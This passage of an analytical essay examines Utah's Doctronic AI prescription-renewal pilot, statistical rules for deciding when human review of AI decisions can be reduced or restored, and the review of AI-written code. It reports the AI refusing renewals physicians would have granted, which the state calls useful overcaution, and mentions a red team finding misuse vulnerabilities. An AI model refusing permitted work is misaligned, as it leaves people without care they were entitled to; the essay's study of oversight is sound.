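| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter | The same, but only for the cases they review |

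The agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two review, so the man may be taking the metformin before a physician looks at his case. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals get no routine review. If the man's renewal is in the monthly sample, he may finish a 30-day supply before anyone reviews the renewal.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10 per cent after that. Under the signed text, however, the 250 are patients counted across all drugs, and physicians review every decision for the next 1,000.

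The state later moved closer to the press version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now leaves phase one separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

Without the change, physicians could have approved prescriptions for 250 patients, nearly all for statins and blood-pressure tablets, and blood thinners could then have gone out without prior approval even though physicians had seen very few of them. The signed drug list has at least nine classes. If those classes are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before prior approval ends for every group. Even so, 250 cases in a group may be too few to reveal rare errors.

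The signed agreement is vaguer about how well the system must perform. It requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no minimum rate of physician agreement that the system must reach before phase two.

The plan also had no silent trial. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its first diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded Doctronic, co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, while the pilot renews prescriptions for drugs that people may take for years.

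### Who answers for a bad renewal

Suppose the man's kidneys have deteriorated since his last check-up, which makes metformin dangerous for him. He doesn't know, so he doesn't tell the AI. The renewal goes out and he ends up in hospital.

He might complain to the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline physicians and act against people who practise medicine without a licence. But under section 15 of the agreement, the Division has agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

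Every renewal carries a physician's name. Under Section 15(D), if that physician relied on the AI, the Division will not act against her under specified rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, as long as her only role was as the named prescriber and she did not deal directly with the patient or another health-care provider.

This protection makes sense for phases two and three, when her name goes on prescriptions she hasn't seen. It would be unfair to take away her licence over a renewal she had no chance to stop. If a pharmacist phones her about the renewal, the protection no longer applies. That is also defensible, because she now has some knowledge and some control, but it gives her a reason to avoid the call.

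In phase one, it is less clear whether the Division could discipline a physician for a careless approval. It might still be able to, because a physician who reads a case and approves it has arguably done more than allow her name to be used.

The man could still sue Doctronic, the physician or both. Section 4 preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, and section 6 makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Under section 8, Doctronic must also cover claims against the AI office and the Division that arise from the company's work.

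The office's FAQ describes the named physician as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Holding her accountable is reasonable in phase one if she has the time and information to review each case. Later, she could become a moral crumple zone, because a patient can sue her over a renewal that went out before she saw it. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable physician does when she oversees a system without approving each case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, says courts have not worked out liability in this area, mostly because nobody has brought them such cases.

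The FAQ also describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". The standards remain in force, but the Division has promised not to enforce some of them in Doctronic's case.

The doctor who first prescribed the metformin may not know that Doctronic has renewed it. The company does not alert her and leaves it to patients to tell her, Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It does send the renewal to Surescripts, where she could look it up. She has no part in the decision, though she may be the only doctor with the man's kidney results.

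### Terms of service and malpractice insurance

The agreement preserved patients' remedies, but Doctronic tried to remove them in its terms of service. According to a 6 May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

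These terms didn't contradict the agreement, because the state had promised only that its own waivers would not take away anyone's remedies. That promise did not stop a company from asking its customers to give them up. A court might have refused to enforce the terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital form in which patients gave up their negligence claims. But that ruling does not bind courts in Utah, and the terms might have discouraged patients who read them from calling a lawyer.

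The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for renewals, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lifting the cap for related claims. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. The FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

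Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, as Stanford Law School reports. Such a policy helps to pay a claim if the company is liable, but the man would still have to prove that it is. Whether the policy also protects the named physician depends on its wording.

The October agreement contains no insurance clause. According to the FAQ, companies must now buy insurance against claims arising from the AI, or self-insure, before they enrol a patient. Self-insured companies pay claims from their own funds, so a patient with a claim against a self-insured start-up depends on the company staying solvent.

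### What the reviewing physician can see

In phase one, the physician can stop a renewal, so she has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but she may not know enough to use it. She can read the AI's interview with the man and his Surescripts record, which shows the drugs he has collected but not his lab results. She could contact him, but he doesn't know about his kidneys either.

According to the May memorandum, a full health record might add kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to either get the record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these and recording why they declined, or leaving the pilot as it was. The office recommended the second option.

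Its main argument was that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone, and clinicians in busy practices approve renewals from a queue with limited review. A strict requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22.1 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. They may go without their drugs, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

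The office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor can at least talk to the patient face to face.

The office's argument that requiring records would add little safety is weak where it relies on physician review in phase one. A physician without the man's kidney results can't make up for their absence, and after phase one she won't see the case until the renewal has gone out.

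The memorandum also describes the drug list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, yet it proposes that patients on certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone have recent lab results on file. For the blood thinners, it also proposes asking patients about bleeding before each renewal, sending any worrying answer to a physician, and adding a physician visit after about 90 days. It also proposes removing flecainide from the list, and the office has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

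### Results of the first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports.

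According to the state's figures, 97 per cent of the recommended renewals were judged appropriate by either the first physician or a second one. Physicians agreed with only 69 per cent of the system's refusals.

Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first physician disagreed with six or seven of those recommendations, and neither physician accepted about two of them. The AI refused the other 28 requests, but physicians would have renewed about nine of those.

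In its slides, the state calls this overcaution good. A needless refusal does less harm than a dangerous renewal, because a physician looks at the case after a refusal. But needless refusals use physician time that the pilot is meant to save, and caution about the 28 doesn't help any patients among the 72 whose recommendations were wrong.

The 97 per cent figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepts it. That rule can only raise the rate above the first physician's 91 per cent, while requiring both to accept it could only lower the rate. Neither rule is obviously right, since physicians disagree about borderline cases. According to the slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement was ordinary variation between doctors.

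A bigger limitation is that the physicians work for Doctronic. They know the company needs good agreement rates to reach phase two, and even an honest doctor who is unsure about a case may give her employer's system the benefit of the doubt.

Using independent physicians as reviewers would still leave other problems. The agreement does not require reviewers to make their own decision before they see the AI's, so automation bias may have led them to agree with it more often. The AI also conducted the interview, and if it failed to ask an important question, the reviewer may not have noticed. Reviewers can agree with the AI at a high rate and still miss errors, as in the earlier example of the two radiologists.

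The figures therefore show that Doctronic's physicians usually accepted the AI's recommendations, but not how often those recommendations were safe. Measuring safety would require physicians outside the company to decide a sample of cases from full health records without seeing the AI's answer, and someone to follow up with the patients. The state has started an independent review. The published percentages allow a rough calculation of how much the physicians contributed to the decisions.

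About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a safety update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which physicians disagreed with its system and rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

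The lack of incidents is mildly reassuring, but it reflects the AI and the physicians together, because physicians were approving every renewal. A patient on an unsuitable drug may also take longer than three months to become ill.

The office also had no robust evidence that the pilot was helping anyone, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. So it may have to decide whether to drop prior approval before it knows what patients gain.

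### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the state's message was essentially "no, you don’t have a say in it".

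The letter also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision. Each time, someone has to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and assess whether the drug still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to cover the checks the board described, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

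This reply fairly answers the claim that AI was already renewing prescriptions alone. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole pilot, because review in phase one cannot ensure that phases two and three meet the standard of care. Even in phase one, approving the man's metformin would fall short of that standard if a reasonable physician would have asked for recent kidney results first.

The board's argument is also weak because it compares the pilot with a careful reassessment by a doctor, which the May memorandum suggests many ordinary renewals don't get. A fair test would compare Doctronic's renewals with those that Utah's clinics actually issue, including the delays and missed doses. Neither the board nor the state had the evidence for this comparison in April.

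Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects to the pilot's safeguards and to where the pilot could lead. Robert Steinbrook, who directs the group's health research, called it a dangerous first step towards more autonomous medical practice. He also urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, not to ignore it.

In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether the software in this newer Utah pilot is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all. Utah's office replies in its FAQ that its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, which is true but doesn't answer either question.

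The dispute changed how Utah reviews pilots. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office, and doctors outside the office review clinical proposals before the office approves them. The office had about forty new proposals to assess when it prepared its slides.

### Doctronic's status since October 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals in mid-July and that the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. In January, Oskowitz had suggested to Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year.

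The twelve-month term ended in late October. The agreement let Doctronic request one extension of up to a year, at least thirty days before the term ended. According to the FAQ, renewal is not automatic and the office decides whether to continue, but the FAQ does not include the office's decision. The last confirmed stage is therefore phase one, in July.

If the office did not grant an extension, the waivers have expired and the ordinary licensing rules apply again. In that case, Doctronic can no longer rely on the agreement to let its AI authorise renewals.

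### Utah's later pilots

Utah had already approved a second company by then. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests, and the AI must hand the request over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state announced three more pilots in October 2026, which could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes. Neither had begun by 8 October.

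The third, Nolla Health, is already running and goes further than Doctronic, because its AI diagnoses acne in adults and issues the first prescription. When Doctronic renews metformin, a doctor has decided at least once that the patient should take it, but a Nolla patient may start a treatment without anyone having made that decision. The state limits the risk by allowing only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and by excluding severe acne and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

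ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages for Nolla. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and finally checks a weekly sample. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

The office's FAQ gives a different schedule for pilots of this kind. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Reviews become weekly in the second stage, and in the third, physicians check at least 10 per cent of cases each month. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no mandatory stops "across hundreds of cases". It is unclear how a first stage of 100 patients would supply hundreds of cases.

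Doctronic would fail the 95 per cent test if only the first physicians' agreement counted, at 91 per cent, but would pass with second opinions included, at 97 per cent. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. The state needs to specify whose agreement counts before it looks at either company's results.

The FAQ also requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then return to approving every prescription. The signed Doctronic agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time but does not include an automatic return to phase one.

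Mello had warned about scope creep when the state approved Legion, and Doctronic's founders had told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Nolla started offering new prescriptions first, within a year of Doctronic's launch, but for treatments where a prescribing mistake is easier to undo. If a cream irritates a patient's skin, she can stop using it on her own, or a physician who reads her case the next day can tell her to stop.

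## Deciding when fewer cases need review

Utah considers ending prior approval for a group of drugs once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions. The invented hospital must also decide how many X-rays its radiologists should approve before they review fewer, and what results would justify the change.

The hospital plans to reduce human review twice. After the first reduction, radiologists will still look at every X-ray, but some patients with a collapsed lung will have gone home before a radiologist sees theirs. The hospital needs evidence that this will be rare and that it can get these patients back in time, which it can test by timing practice recalls. After the second reduction, nobody will look at most of the X-rays. Before making that change, the hospital needs evidence that the error rate is low and stable, and a sample large enough to show when the rate rises.

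### The rule of three

Suppose radiologists check 250 suggested discharges and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each case has the same chance *p* of a serious error and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

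(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This 95 per cent upper bound is 1.2 per cent after 250 clean cases and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and advises using it when there are more than 30 cases. The hospital needs 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that such errors affect at most one patient in 1,000. If there is one error in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.47 per cent for 1,000 cases.

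The upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a conservative estimate can lead to worse decisions later. If the hospital's doctors make serious errors in 0.8 per cent of cases and the hospital compares that with the system's upper bound of 1.2 per cent, it may reject a better system only because the trial was short.

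### When the rule gives false comfort

The hospital knows only about errors that someone noticed. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the system's errors, the upper bound on its error rate after *n* cases with no detected error becomes about 3/(*c* × *n*). After 1,000 such cases, the bound is 0.375 per cent if the radiologist catches 80 per cent of errors and 0.75 per cent if the radiologist catches 40 per cent. The hospital can estimate *c* by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, likewise treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state as an assumption.

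The cases may also depend on one another. If 100 patients each renew a drug ten times and the system handles each patient the same way every time, the 1,000 renewals provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The bound is then 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

Changing the model also weakens the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers how to show that a new version of a self-driving car has at most about 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it is enough for the old version to have driven 69 million miles without a death. If they are only 99 per cent certain, the new version must also drive about 19 million miles. These figures assume strong engineering evidence for the old version. Without it, the rule of three would require about 275 million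 miles. Few developers of medical AI could claim even 99 per cent certainty that an update made nothing worse, given that a change of image format was enough to ruin the kidney model.

An average can hide a group at higher risk. If only 30 of the hospital's 1,000 clean cases involve patients with emphysema, the bound for those patients is about 10 per cent. The hospital should apply the rule to each group separately and keep full review for any group with too few cases.

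### Why agreement is weak evidence

Counting serious errors takes expert time, so organisations often count how many suggestions reviewers accept instead. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an AI agent more autonomy when reviewers correct it less often than before and a person authorises the change. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This comparison can identify operators who never override a system known to make errors and so are not reviewing it.

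Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. The people were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they and the models differed. Competent reviewers also disagree with each other. If two doctors agree on 90 per cent of cases, a rule that requires 95 per cent agreement would fail a third competent doctor. A system would pass it most easily if its reviewers deferred to it.

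DERM, a skin cancer detection system made by the British company Skin Analytics, shows how misleading the agreement rate can be. It assesses close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on its use at two English hospital trusts in 2021 and 2022. When DERM judged all of a patient's lesions benign, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed the case within 48 hours and could overturn the discharge. The trusts switched to a new version of DERM partway through this period.

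| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Skin cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Agreement was slightly lower with the new version than with the old one, but the number of cancers found among DERM's discharges fell from twelve to none. A hospital that relied on agreement would have concluded that the new version was worse.

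### Blinded second review and follow-up

To find out who was right, the hypothetical hospital can draw a random sample of past decisions and give a second radiologist the X-ray and the patient's notes, without the suggestion or the first radiologist's decision. If the two radiologists disagree, a third settles the case without knowing who gave which answer. The sample has to include suggestions that the first radiologist accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing agreements to catch rubber-stamping.

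Some errors don't show on the X-ray, so the hospital also needs to follow up patients, for example by checking whether anyone it sent home came back within a month with a collapsed lung. This takes time, and patients may go to a different hospital.

Incomplete follow-up is the main weakness of the DERM result. In 1,049 of the 1,783 version B cases, the second reader agreed with the discharge, so a missed cancer would have been found only if the patient returned. In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note that the share of referred patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9 to 8.0 per cent at one trust and from 15.5 to 9.7 per cent at the other when the trusts began using version B. A better algorithm shouldn't change how many referred patients have cancer. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many later patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result and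 that the study counted them as cancer-free.

In a published *Response*, the original team accepts that the point about missing data is partly correct but denies that it substantially undermines the results. The team adds that DERM was still exceeding its targets on about 30,000 lesions at eleven sites. That is a lot of evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing outcomes behind the reported zero. For zero events in 1,783 cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.17 per cent, but it applies only if all 1,783 outcomes are known.

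Thomas and colleagues, who include company staff, concluded that the evidence supported removing the second reader for low-risk lesions. The health service has been more cautious. NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, suggests in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) that new sites may want a second read for "an agreed number of interactions". NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* allows a site to drop the second read once there is "local confidence" in how the site uses DERM. Neither document gives a number of cases, so each hospital has to choose its own.

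Both documents keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three-year evaluation because there are too few cases. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and only one was a basal cell carcinoma. DERM caught it, but one cancer is too few to estimate how often the system would miss them.

### Whether the safeguard hides the system's own performance

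Under prior approval, reviewers keep removing the system's mistakes, so counting only injured patients doesn't show how the system would do alone. The hospital should also count the mistakes that reviewers blocked. Suppose nobody came to harm in 1,000 cases, but radiologists blocked 20 dangerous discharges. The system alone would have made at least 20 serious errors, or 2 per cent of cases. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly recommends tracking near misses and the mishaps that a human operator prevented.

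It can be hard to tell whether an intervention prevented anything. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that when a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that it had to brake. Analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened, and the answer depends on their model. Checking is easier in the hospital, where a scan the same evening can show whether the lung had collapsed. It is harder at a bank, because if the loan officer refuses a loan that the system recommended approving, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

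Salako and Muhammad also found that logs that record failures but not their type can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. The hospital should therefore log needless stays and dangerous discharges separately.

Review can also make a system look worse than it is. *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The radiologist will sometimes be wrong to override the system, which is another reason to have someone settle disagreements.

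Part of the objection still holds. Ward staff may behave differently once they know that no radiologist has approved a discharge, and records from prior approval cannot show how. Reviewing every case after the fact can show this, because the system acts before a radiologist looks at the case. This is a good reason to include that stage between prior approval and sampling.

The hospital can also limit how much depends on early evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. A new type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification and over 100 million in its lifetime, so testing can't show that it will be safe throughout. The tests only have to justify confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. The hospital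 could similarly start with young patients who have a minor cough and add other groups as results come in.

### What a monthly sample can find

Suppose the system makes 2,000 discharge decisions a month and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, or ten a month. With a 10 per cent sample, radiologists review 200 cases. The chance that none of them contains an error is 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. With a 5 per cent sample of 100 cases, that chance is about 39 per cent. If the reviewers recognise only 80 per cent of the errors they see, the chances of finding at least one fall to 55 and 33 per cent.

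Even the 10 per cent sample contains only one of the ten errors on average. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, the hospital needs to review about 600 cases. This takes three months at 10 per cent, by which time the system will have made about 30 errors, and six months at 5 per cent, by which time it will have made about 60.

Small samples are also slow to reveal a change. If the error rate doubled to 1 per cent, the 10 per cent sample would contain an average of two errors a month instead of one, but two errors are also common in months when the rate has not changed. An alarm set at four errors would go off by chance in only about 2 per cent of months, but after the doubling it would still fail to go off in about 86 per cent of months. Combining several months of results makes the alarm more reliable but delays it.

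### Random and risk-based samples

The hospital could find more errors by reviewing cases that look risky. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients are over 80 or have unclear X-rays, and they account for six of the ten errors. Reviewing all 200 would find six errors, compared with an average of one in a random sample of the same size.

But those six errors don't show the overall rate, because dividing six by 200 gives 3 per cent, six times the true figure. Like planting errors, the method also depends on somebody already knowing where the risk is.

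A random sample gives every case the same chance of review, so reviewers can find errors that nobody expected and estimate the error rate. The hospital can review all the risky cases and a random share of the rest, then weight the results. If it reviews one in ten of the other 1,800 cases, each error it finds there counts as about ten.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, applies a similar principle to fraud detection. A fraud score ranks transactions by suspicion, but a bank needs random audits to justify letting the system approve or block them without an analyst. In simulated audits on three sets of financial data, assuming that risk stayed constant, Deng's method automated between 67 and 84 per cent of decisions. It reduced review work by less than that, because people still had to audit some automated decisions. In one case, the system handled 81 per cent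 of decisions automatically, but people had to review 43 per cent of all cases.

### Rules for restoring review

Factories have had rules for reducing inspection since 1943, when the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan that alternates between full inspection and sampling. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011) gives a current version. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects, and then check only a fraction. If they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. During full inspection, a second inspector checks a sample of the items that passed, and if she finds a defect, the count starts again.

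Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives a formula for the share of items that inspectors check in the long run:

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

Here *f* is the sampling fraction, *p* the error rate and *i* the number of consecutive clean items inspectors need before they can start sampling. With a 10 per cent sample and a required run of 300, they check 13 per cent of items if the error rate is 0.1 per cent, 33 per cent if it is 0.5 per cent and 69 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Checking therefore increases automatically when quality falls, provided the inspectors notice the defects.

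Returning to full inspection after a single defect can be disruptive. In the hospital's example, it would happen in most months even if a defect rate of 0.5 per cent were acceptable. One variant allows an isolated defect and restores full inspection only if another soon follows, but ASTM rules it out for defects that could endanger people. For those, the customer may insist that every item be inspected. By that standard, the hospital should not tolerate even one discharge with an obvious collapsed lung.

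Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. His method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent and the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, audits that are four months old on average have to show a rate below 0.6 per cent. Under the rule of three, that takes 500 cases without an error instead of 300.

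The hospital can also watch for changes in its patients and equipment. El Arab and colleagues describe studies in which important changes in the data left overall performance figures almost untouched, and one in which false alarms varied with the make of scanner. Its rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for reducing review again |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous discharge, whether or not the patient came to harm | Prior approval for every patient of that type | An investigation finds the cause, and a new run of cases meets the limit |
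| Sampled errors exceed the limit | After-the-fact review of every case | Blinded review puts the rate below the limit |
| A shift in patients, scanners or the share of discharges | A larger random sample from the affected group | Results for that group meet the limit |
| A new model version or image format | A silent trial, then prior approval | The new version has enough evidence of its own |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | The hospital stops counting their approvals as evidence | They pass a new test with a lighter workload or better training |

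Restoring review should be easier than reducing it. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent loses autonomy automatically when its results get worse, but regains it only with fresh evidence and a person's authorisation. At the hospital, any radiologist or the statistician who tracks the sample could restore full review. Only the medical director could reduce it again, after the statistician had presented the evidence.

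The developer should supply data but have no vote. Thomas and colleagues would have the manufacturer agree how many cases need a second read, which gives a company with a commercial interest too much influence. Under the ASTM standard, only the customer can accept the goods. The hospital also has an interest in cutting review. NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, estimated that hospital use of DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. The director who decides on review should therefore not have a savings target that depends on that decision.

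All these rules require people who can review cases. ASTM allows sampling only where enough staff are nearby to resume full inspection quickly. If the hospital has moved its radiologists to other work, it may have to stop using the system until they return.

### Who answers for the cases nobody checks

Under prior approval, a radiologist who lets a dangerous discharge through has to explain why she approved it. With a 10 per cent sample, about nine of the ten errors each month reach patients without anyone approving them. The medical director chose the sample size and the error limit, so the director has to explain why that risk was acceptable. The director knew roughly how many patients the system would get wrong, though couldn't have known which ones.

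The radiologist is still responsible for the cases in her sample and should report any pattern she notices. The statistician is responsible for drawing the sample fairly, and the developer for announcing every update. The director has a partial excuse if any of them withholds a warning, but no excuse for keeping the threshold after receiving one.

The hospital can make this clear by keeping a signed record of each reduction in review. The record should include the error limit, the number and age of the cases behind the decision, the groups with too little evidence, any objections from the radiologists, and the expected number of unreviewed errors. Signing off on that last figure may be uncomfortable, but the errors are foreseeable whether or not the record includes it.

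Staying within an error limit also doesn't excuse ignoring a known mistake. ASTM states that its quality limits give a supplier no right to deliver an item it knows to be defective. Likewise, if a nurse phones to say that a discharged patient's X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the hospital has to call the patient back, even if the month's error rate is well within the limit.

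## Approving AI-written code and the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking steps such as editing files and running commands, can write code much faster than people can read it. This makes review harder to plan for at a software company than at a hospital, which can work out how many radiologists it needs because X-rays arrive no faster than patients do. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose output rose from 3.5 to 70 proposed changes per engineer per week as the models improved. Nobody on the team reviews the code. An engineer reviewing 70 changes a week would have 34 minutes for each if she spent a full forty-hour week on review, and about two and a half minutes if she spent the three hours that developers typically do.

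Most companies haven't gone that far, but they face the same pressure. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) reports that reviewing and integrating code, rather than writing it, is now the slow step for a team at Google.

### One code change from request to release

Suppose the company that makes the bank's credit system wants to stop it penalising businesses that close every winter. An engineer asks an AI agent to make the system ignore months without sales if they are seasonal. The agent edits six files and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared code. But the new code ignores any two months without sales in a row, so a shop that lost all its customers two months ago now looks as healthy as the ice-cream kiosk.

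Automated tests run first. The agent wrote some of them along with the code, including one for a kiosk that closes every January and February. All the tests pass because none covers a failing shop. If an agent misreads a request, its tests are likely to contain the same misreading.

A second AI model then reviews the change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a review model checks every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to it are positive. Those reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many errors the model misses. The reviewer and the code generator are also part of the same model, so they may share blind spots. In the example, the review model points out a slow database query, and the agent fixes it. The review model doesn't flag the rule about empty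 months, because nothing in the code shows what the engineer meant by "seasonal". OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that reviewers of real code often work from incomplete specifications.

Next, one of the engineer's colleagues opens the pull request. She sees passing tests, a resolved comment and 400 changed lines. She reads the agent's summary, skims the code and clicks "approve". The company releases the change to one bank, spends two days watching for crashes and then releases it to the other banks. Nothing crashes, and the bad loans take months to show up.

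By convention, approving a change means that the approver has read it, understands it well enough to judge it and thinks it is fit to merge. Approval doesn't guarantee that the code has no bugs, and the author remains responsible too. This convention made sense when the author had thought about every line before a second person checked it. When an agent writes the code, the approver may be the first person to read it. If the company also lets the engineer who instructed the agent approve the result, she has to do the work of both author and reviewer.

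### How much AI-written code people still steer

Google says AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25 per cent in October 2024. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes as of September 2026. But about 88 per cent of changes still needed people to set the direction, correct the work over several rounds or rewrite core parts, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that humans remain involved even though parts of AI research are becoming automated.

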